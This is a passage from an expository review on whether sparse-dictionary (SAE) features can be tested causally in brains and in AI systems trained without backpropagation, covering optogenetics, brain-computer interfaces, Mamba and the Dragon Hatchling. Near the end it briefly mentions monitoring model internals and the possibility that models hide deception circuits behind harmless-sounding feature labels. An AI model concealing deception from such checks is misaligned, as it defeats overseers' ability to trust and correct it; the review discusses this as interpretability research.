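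The mice might have learned only that one artificial sensation meant water. Only one of seven succeeded in its first session. The other six first had sessions that paired stimulation with faint stripes, and the researchers rewarded correct licks even when there were no stripes. Three of the seven eventually learned to distinguish two groups of randomly chosen neurons. The stronger evidence against this simple explanation is that mice transferred what they had learned to new groups of tuned neurons, which the researchers had never stimulated, but not to new random groups. The researchers tested this transfer in only four mice.

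Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues came closer to testing a dictionary in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (2019), because they found their groups of neurons by decomposing recorded activity. They used singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, to find neurons that were active together, and a statistical model to find the members that best predicted the rest. They measured performance as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

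| Stimulation | What the mouse saw | Performance without it | Performance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two highly predictive neurons from the "lick" group | Faint stripes | 58% | 83% |
| 6–13 neurons outside the group | Clear stripes | 82% | 67% |

Stimulating less predictive members of the "lick" group did not make the group respond more reliably. Without stripes, stimulating the two predictive neurons activated the whole group on only about 5% of trials. Performance was 71% on those trials and 18% when only part of the group responded. The researchers sorted the trials by brain activity, so this last comparison doesn't cleanly test causation. Alertness might make a mouse's cortex more excitable and also make the mouse more likely to lick.

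Later work has extended the method. According to the review *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits*, stimulating chosen place cells, which fire at particular locations, biased where mice went in a virtual environment. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes stimulating neurons in primary visual cortex that prefer the same orientation while recording from surrounding areas. A decoder trained only on visual responses could classify the activity that stimulation produced. Such recordings can show whether a stimulated pattern reaches areas that might use it.

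All these experiments show that activity in selected neurons can affect behaviour in a way that matches what those neurons respond to, but not that the effect depends on one exact direction in activity space. Two random sets of 20 neurons from a group of 40 might produce the same behaviour, even though they share only ten neurons on average, which gives their patterns an average cosine of 0.5. The stimulated neurons also activate others, so the final pattern differs from the one the experimenter imposed.

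To test an atom, researchers would have to reproduce its weights across neurons, exciting the cells with positive weights and silencing any with negative ones. The 2019 experiments only excited cells. A good control would shuffle the weights among the same neurons, which keeps the total stimulation constant but destroys the pattern. The researchers should write down the atom's label in advance and give no reward on stimulation trials. Even then, the mouse's behaviour might show only that it noticed the stimulation, not what it perceived. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* cites evidence that rodents can perceive the activation of a single neuron.

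Stimulating each neuron with a precise weight is also difficult. In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, researchers had to test each neuron's sensitivity to light and set the laser power for each one. Light can also activate neighbouring cells. The method in *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* reduces this problem by measuring how each neuron responds to nearby stimulation and then moving the targets, which takes several hundred milliseconds per pattern. The effects of stimulation can also fade over trials or reverse with the animal's behavioural state, according to *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*, so timing matters too.

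### Patterns that monkeys can learn to produce

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, had two monkeys produce the patterns themselves to move a cursor through a brain-computer interface. The interface converted the activity of 85 to 91 units in motor cortex, each the signal from one electrode, into cursor velocity. Each day, the researchers found a ten-dimensional space, called the intrinsic manifold, that captured the main ways the units varied together. They then changed the conversion in one of two ways.

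Suppose a monkey controls a cursor with three neurons. A and B always rise and fall together, while C varies independently. The cursor first moves right when A and B are active. If the interface changes so that C moves the cursor right, the monkey can succeed with patterns it already produces, so the change is within the manifold. If the cursor instead follows A minus B, the monkey has to make A and B fire differently, which requires activity outside the manifold.

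The monkeys regained good control within hours after changes within the manifold but learned little after changes outside it. When the original conversion returned, performance dipped briefly only after changes within the manifold, another sign of learning. Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of change for initial difficulty, the angle between the old and new conversions, and how much individual units would have to change their tuning. They suggest that learning outside the manifold might take several days of practice.

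This is good evidence that the space of existing activity patterns reflects a real constraint on the brain, at least over a few hours. It doesn't favor any particular set of atoms, because PCA components, randomly rotated components and dictionary atoms can all describe the same ten-dimensional space.

Researchers could use the same interface to test atoms by comparing two conversions inside the manifold. In one, each direction of cursor movement would follow a single atom, and in the other, a mixture of atoms. If monkeys can control the atoms separately, they should learn the first conversion faster when the two are otherwise matched. Because a computer reads the activity, the results would show only what motor cortex can produce, not which directions other brain areas read.

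### Deleting atoms from a model of a recording

Freeman and colleagues ran ablation tests on POYO+, their decoder of mouse recordings. Across twelve separately trained SAEs, deleting the atoms tuned to stripes at 0 degrees lowered the model's accuracy for that direction and hardly affected its accuracy for other directions. Deleting atoms associated with SST cells reduced accuracy at identifying SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 and did not affect accuracy for VIP recordings. Some information about SST cells remained because other atoms carried information about both cell types.

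The first result shows that POYO+ uses those atoms to predict the direction of the stripes, but not that the mouse uses them. POYO+ works from a recording of neurons that have already fired, so deleting an atom can change the model's predictions but cannot affect the mouse's neural activity or behavior.

The SST result is even less informative because it measures the accuracy of a separate classifier, not of POYO+. Freeman and colleagues also chose which atoms to delete by their weights in a similar classifier, and removing inputs that a classifier relies on should lower its accuracy whatever the atoms mean. To test the animal, researchers could search for a pattern of neural activity that strongly activates an atom in POYO+, induce that pattern in a mouse's visual cortex, and see whether the mouse behaves as the atom's label predicts.

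### Networks that undo the change

No published study appears to have steered an energy-based network with dictionary atoms, but the equations predict a complication. Take the earlier network for the bear at the river, with hidden unit h and outputs s (sound) and m (smell). With the outputs free, the energy is

E = ½[(h − 1)² + (s − h)² + (m − h)²]

and all three units settle at 1. Now raise h to 2 and let the outputs follow, so that all three are at 2. The first term pulls h back towards 1, and the outputs come back with it. If each step moves the activity by 0.1 times the slope of the energy, 76% of the change in the outputs remains after 13 steps and 7% after 100. A researcher who waited for the network to settle would find no effect, although both outputs depend entirely on h.

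One solution is to hold h at 2, which makes both outputs settle at 2. Another is to apply a constant push b, which moves h to 1 + b. The outputs should be free during this test, because fixing them at 0 and 1, as during training, makes h settle at (2 + b)/3 and reduces the effect of the push to a third.

A constant push can also change units that the researcher did not target. In a sparse coding network with the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a small push b on the first unit raises its activity by 1.56b and lowers the second unit's by 0.94b, as long as both stay active. The second unit's activity falls because overlapping atoms compete. Holding the activity of the whole layer fixed would isolate the first unit's direct effect on later layers.

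A Hopfield network behaves differently because it has many resting states. Suppose it rests in memory ξ¹ and a constant push of strength b favours memory ξ². Ignoring interference from other memories, unit i receives the input ξ¹ᵢ + bξ²ᵢ. No unit switches while b is below 1, but once b exceeds 1, every unit on which the two memories disagree switches, and the network stays in ξ² after the push ends. Testing only one strength could therefore suggest either that the direction has no effect or that it fully determines the network's state.

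Brains can also undo a change. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a part of the motor cortex that is active while a mouse waits to make a planned movement. This area's activity recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced it in one hemisphere, but when they silenced it in both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. This suggests that the intact hemisphere had restored activity in the silenced one.

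In a spiking network, adding an atom fitted to spike counts might require 0.3 extra spikes from a unit that can fire only whole ones. Researchers could add one spike on 30% of runs, or inject a steady current that raises the unit's average count by 0.3. Evolved picture networks are easier to test because researchers can add an atom to a layer's activity at every pixel, redraw the picture, and check whether only the labelled part changes.

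### Which tools need a backward pass

Researchers can sometimes backpropagate through a network that learned without backpropagation. They can compute gradients through an evolved or predictive-coding network if they know its equations and its units have usable derivatives. In a spiking network, they can get approximate gradients with a surrogate, but they cannot use either method in a brain.

| Tool | What it needs from the learner | Substitute without a backward pass | Cost of the substitute |
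|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting an ordinary dictionary, labelling atoms, training probes | Recorded activity, with inputs or labels | Not needed | None |
| Ablation and steering | A way to change activity and observe the result | Not needed | None |
| Gradient attribution | A backward pass | Ablating each active atom in turn | One run per active atom for each input |
| Training a dictionary on its effect on the output | A backward pass for each training example | Changing each neuron slightly in turn | One run per neuron for each example |

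Gradient attribution uses one backward pass to estimate the effect of ablating each atom. The pass gives g, the gradient of the output with respect to the activity, and ablating atom i changes the output by about −zᵢ(g·dᵢ). Ablating atoms one at a time needs no gradient and measures each effect exactly. This is practical in an artificial network because ablating an inactive atom changes nothing, so only the active atoms need to be tested. With 40 of 4,096 atoms active, each input takes 41 forward runs, including one without any ablation.

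A dictionary can be trained on its effect on the output, with a penalty when substituting its reconstruction changes what the network does. In the opening example, this penalty would not favour keeping the second atom. Estimating the necessary gradient for 768 neurons would take 769 runs per example, or 769 million runs for a million examples. Researchers could use fewer runs by fitting several ordinary dictionaries and keeping the one that disturbs the output least, but they would only be choosing among dictionaries trained without using the output. They could also train a differentiable copy of the later layers, although the atoms might then reflect the copy's errors.

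Energy-based networks allow a substitute that takes much less work, based on the same principle as equilibrium propagation. Near a settled state, a weak push on one unit moves a second unit exactly as much as the same push on the second would move the first. In the river network, pushing the sound output upward with force b raises h by b, so pushing h with force b must raise the sound output by b. Researchers can therefore estimate how pushing along any atom would change the output by comparing the network's settled states with and without a weak push on the output.

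Testing 1,000 atoms in an animal's brain, with 20 seven-second trials for each, would take about 39 hours. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026) notes that exhaustive causal mapping scales poorly with the number of targets, and describes studies that stimulate groups of neurons and use sparse reconstruction to infer individual connections. The same approach could apply to atoms if only a few affect a behaviour and their effects add. Compressed sensing suggests that researchers could then test far fewer combinations than there are atoms.

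Researchers can also choose each stimulation pattern based on the results so far. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (2024) does this with a model that assumes the population's dynamics are low-dimensional, and tests the method on simulations and on existing recordings from mouse motor cortex. The assumption reduces the number of trials needed, but it is risky for testing a large dictionary because a rarely active feature contributes little to the main dimensions of activity, so the procedure might never choose a pattern that tests it.

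## Whether the tools would carry over to AI trained in another way

Some researchers expect future AI systems to work more like brains and to learn without backpropagation. Some people argue that dictionaries would still work on such systems because features come mainly from the world and the task, so different learners should arrive at similar ones. Sceptics reply that a dictionary also depends on how a learner stores and updates its knowledge. Both sides rely on indirect arguments, because no published study appears to have fitted a dictionary to a highly capable artificial system trained without backpropagation.

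### Why different learners might converge

In the essay *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that different networks form analogous features and connect them in analogous ways. Part of their evidence was that curve detectors appeared in several image networks of different design. Detecting curves helps with almost any visual task, so a capable learner is likely to do it. However, all of these networks had learned from photographs by backpropagation, and the essay presented universality as speculative.

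Even in small networks, it is hard to establish that two learners have found the same solution. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the algorithm used by networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 study found this account incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 study found both incomplete.

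The broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. They argue that fewer representations suit a model that handles more tasks, that a larger model is more likely to find a good one, and that deep networks favour simple solutions. The last reason may depend partly on gradient descent, so it is the riskiest to extend to other learners.

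"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" found that better language models matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar. But the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or just weak alignment.

A dictionary would transfer between two learners if every pair of inputs had the same inner product in both, because the activity of one would then be a rotation of the activity of the other. The same codes would fit both learners, and only the atoms would need rotating. Partial agreement on similarity doesn't guarantee this. A low agreement score doesn't rule out shared features either, since Liu and colleagues showed that identical features in different random mixtures can score below 0.1.

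John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents gives conditions under which two learners must share a variable. Suppose we flip a biased coin 1,000 times and split the flips into two halves. The coin's bias is a natural latent if, once we know it, one half gives no further information about the other, and if either half alone is enough to work out the bias. The second condition holds only approximately, because 500 flips give the bias to within about two percentage points.

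Suppose another learner explains the same flips with its own variable M, and the two halves X₁ and X₂ are also independent once M is fixed. We can calculate Λ from either half, so with M fixed the two results are independent. But the results are always equal, so they cannot vary while M is fixed. M therefore determines Λ, whatever else M contains.

This proof does not depend on a particular learning algorithm, so it applies to more learners than the other two arguments. But it assumes that both learners make the same predictions, and it does not show how either one encodes the variable. For example, the earlier lookup table for ten on-off features determines every feature without giving any of them its own direction. Everyday concepts might also meet the two conditions only loosely.

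Kumar and colleagues' picture networks are a counterexample to any simple version of convergence, because the two networks in each pair drew nearly the same picture but had very different internal activity. However, each network drew only one picture, and the case for convergence is stronger for learners that face many tasks.

### Dictionaries for Mamba

The closest evidence comes from language models that are not transformers. A transformer can access each earlier token directly, whereas Mamba, a state-space model, compresses earlier tokens into a hidden state of fixed size. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared SAE features from the two designs and found most of them quite similar. It also found similar circuits for induction, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The study acknowledges that SAEs find only some of a model's features, and that the rarer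 ones they miss might differ more between models.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026) ran Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and matched each of Mamba's 12,288 atoms with the most similar of Pythia's 32,768. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of tokens on which both atoms are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They classed 99.98% of Mamba's atoms as aligned.

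An atom counted as aligned if its score was above 0.35, and the highest score was only 0.41. If two atoms are each active on 100 tokens, a score of 0.41 means they share about 58 of them. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cutoff after looking at the scores, and they acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs. The baseline matters because the score expected by chance depends on how often the atoms are active. Two unrelated atoms that are each active on 1% of tokens would score about 0.005, but two that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33.

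They also describe a Mamba atom that responds to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some foreign words in capitals, while the matching Pythia atom responds only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated details. But Pythia's dictionary was more than twice as large, and a larger dictionary can split features more finely, so the difference might come from the SAEs.

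Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about other learning rules, because the two models differ in architecture but were both trained by backpropagation to predict the next token. Nagaraj and colleagues also recorded the vector that passes from layer to layer, not the hidden state in which Mamba keeps its memory of the text. According to Barez and colleagues, research on transformers has not explained how such states store and update information.

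Changes in architecture can already cause problems for existing tools. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Barez and colleagues point out that editing the activity in one layer can change which subnetworks later layers use, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes directly from the edit. However, researchers have adapted steering and several other methods to Mamba and similar models, with varying success.

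### If the system keeps learning

Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so a dictionary that fits the model on release day will still fit it a year later. If a system kept learning while in use, its features could change direction. Suppose a feature turns by 5 degrees a day. If it always turns the same way, it is perpendicular to the dictionary atom that originally matched it after 18 days. If each day's turn is in a new random direction, the cosine between the feature and the atom falls to about 0.68 after 100 days and 0.25 after a year, when the atom captures only about 6% of the feature's variance.

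Brains do change in this way. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) recorded how neurons in mice responded to the same odours over several weeks (*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*). A classifier fitted to the first day's responses performed close to chance on responses recorded about a month later.

Reconstruction error would rise with most drift, but some could go undetected. If two features exchanged directions, the old dictionary would reconstruct the activity as well as before, but both labels would be wrong. An exact exchange is unlikely, but a feature could easily drift towards a direction already labelled as another feature.

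Researchers can check whether the features have moved by copying the system at intervals, turning off learning in each copy, and running the same test inputs through it. If all the features have moved together, so that the new activity is a rotation of the old, researchers can estimate the rotation from about as many inputs as there are neurons and apply it to the dictionary. If the features have moved separately, researchers will have to refit the dictionary and check every label.

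Activity may also be the wrong thing to record, because a network can store facts in connections that change within seconds. Suppose it associates a pattern k, of length one, with a pattern v by adding vkᵀ to its connection matrix. When k appears again, multiplying the added term by k gives v. Until then, the network's activity may contain no trace of the association.

Researchers could fit a dictionary to the connections instead, treating the matrix as one long vector. But 1,000 neurons have a million possible connections. And after the network has stored 500 associations, the matrix is a sum of 500 terms, which is not sparse unless older associations fade. Transformers already have a milder version of this problem, because they store information about earlier tokens that an SAE fitted to the current token's activity does not cover. A successor that computed with the timing of spikes would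 need a different kind of vector that preserved their order.

### The Dragon Hatchling

Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a language model whose connections change as it reads. It has fixed weights, which it learns in training, and a matrix σ of temporary connections that serves as its working memory. When neuron i is active in one layer and neuron j then becomes active in the next, the connection between them changes by

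change in σ(i, j) = Y(i)X(j)

where Y(i) and X(j) are the two neurons' activities. This is a Hebbian rule. With 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the model performed about as well on language and translation as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size trained on the same data.

Kosowski and colleagues argue that individual connections in the model can be interpreted. After the model was trained on translated speeches from the European Parliament, one connection strengthened at mentions of currencies and another at mentions of countries. The currency connection responded to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling". The researchers tested it on 50 new sentences about currencies and 50 about other topics in European politics. A randomly chosen currency sentence gave a higher value than a randomly chosen one of the others about 95% of the time.

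The new sentences make it unlikely that the match was a coincidence, but the researchers found this connection by searching for one that tracked currencies. Another of their models has 8,192 neurons per block, and so 67 million possible connections per block, which makes a few good examples weak evidence about a typical connection. Because the comparison sentences did not mention currencies, the connection might also respond to money or trade in general. The researchers also did not change the connection in this test, so the result doesn't show that the model uses it to translate.

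Kosowski and colleagues plausibly attribute the connections' selectivity to sparse activity. If two neurons are each active on 5% of tokens, independently of each other, they are both active on only 0.25%, so a connection can be much more selective than either of its neurons. In a model with 65,536 neurons, between 4% and 7.5% of one layer's activities were above zero while the model memorised a new string of letters, and about 2.5% while the string repeated.

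None of this is evidence about learning without backpropagation. The Hebbian changes happen while the model runs, but its fixed weights determine which neurons become active, and those weights are trained by backpropagation. In a preliminary experiment, Kosowski and colleagues blocked gradients from passing backward in time, but gradients still passed backward through the layers at each moment, so this experiment also used backpropagation.

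The architecture, which gives the model a very large number of neurons and prevents negative activity, probably does more to make the units readable. An SAE fitted to these neurons might have little to separate. It would also miss the contents of σ, so a dictionary whose atoms are patterns of connections would be a more useful extension.

### What people who expect brain-like AI say about reading it

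AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that human-level AI may learn in roughly the way the brain does. In his account, the cortex and some other large parts of the brain learn from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives. An artificial version would contain an enormous set of unlabelled patterns, defined in terms of one another, that would keep changing as the system learned. Byrnes thinks interpreting these patterns would be useful but difficult.

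Byrnes's model of the brain also includes something close to a linear probe: "thought assessors", circuits that learn to predict, from the current thought, signals that the innate part will later send, such as those for pain or food. Because the assessors keep learning, they could follow features as they drift, which a fixed dictionary cannot do. However, each assessor needs a reliable signal to learn from. Pain provides one, but nobody has an equivalent for something like an intention to deceive.

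Kosowski and colleagues argue that interpretability approximately describes what a model is doing now, but does not necessarily reveal where its actions will lead. They hope instead for a theory that uses tests on smaller systems to predict how very large ones behave over long periods. Such a theory would reduce the need to label features, but it remains a goal for future work, and their experiments so far do not test such predictions.

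### How well SAEs work on today's models

Language models are the most favourable setting for SAEs, since researchers can record billions of vectors and intervene easily. Even there, the results have disappointed many researchers. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* and gave SAE research a lower priority. When the team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activity, simple probes on the raw activity generalised better to new kinds of request than probes on SAE codes did.

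*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other large evaluations with similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as judging whether a name belonged to a basketball player, and found that SAE codes did not beat the raw activity even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also both better than an SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept.

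Peng and colleagues reply that all of these tasks start from a known concept. An SAE calculates its code from the activity, so the code cannot contain information about the concept that the activity lacks. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it.

This defence works well for headlines, because researchers can check a proposed property against the number of clicks, and it doesn't matter whether the language model uses that property. It is weaker when the aim is to discover which concepts a model uses, since Heap and colleagues found that atoms from untrained models can have descriptions as convincing as those from trained ones. With an unfamiliar kind of AI, researchers would have few known concepts to test, which favours SAEs, but also few independent ways to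 check the SAEs' results.

The largest interpretability teams have also changed their goals. In December 2025, Nanda and Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems on which progress can be measured. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

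One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors need to inspect the activity directly. That is an argument for reading internals by whatever method works, not for rejecting SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) had called SAEs a valuable tool in June and introduced a new kind, the turn-averaged SAE.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) poses a more radical challenge, with the working hypothesis that networks may not need dictionaries at all. Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 essay on universality, now argues that it was a mistake to blame superposition for the unreadable late layers of InceptionV1, the image network studied in much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change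 in the model's size or training data.

If Cammarata is right, researchers facing a new kind of AI should start with its individual units and fit a dictionary only if those prove unreadable. Small design choices would also be able to decide whether units are readable, making readability harder to predict from today's models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post on this work and a related study, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the work to transfer to models with unpublished designs, but perhaps only until fully recurrent architectures become the norm.

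The faults that SAEs show on language models limit how much they should be trusted on other systems. Some of these faults come from the fitting procedure, such as atoms that change with the random initialization, and these would occur with any learner. Others arise when a model's features do not match the SAE's assumptions, and these could be milder in a system whose features were sparse and additive. Researchers would need independent evidence that a system had such features.

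### What could transfer

The mathematics of sparse recovery would apply unchanged to AI trained in another way, because it concerns only the activity vectors. But its guarantees hold only if those vectors meet certain conditions, and results from language models would not justify confidence that a new learner's activity meets them.

Most of the software would also work, since it only needs a table of numbers. Researchers would still have to choose what to put in the table, such as settled states, spike counts or temporary connections. Tools that use gradients would need the substitutes described earlier.

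A trained dictionary is much less portable because its atoms are directions in the activity of one network's neurons. To reuse it, researchers could run the same inputs through both systems and fit a linear map from the new activity to the old. For two systems with 768 neurons each, the map has 589,824 entries, so fitting it would take many more inputs than a simple check. A successful map would show that the new system contains information about the old features. It could not reveal features that only the new system has, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. Researchers would have to look for those in the part of the new activity that the old dictionary leaves unexplained.

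Trusting feature labels is the easiest habit to carry over to AI trained in another way, and the most dangerous. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a harmless-sounding label can contribute to deception, and that a model may contain a deception circuit even if none is found in a simplified stand-in for it. When an atom in an unfamiliar system is labelled "honesty", the label should count as a guess until it passes an intervention test in that system.
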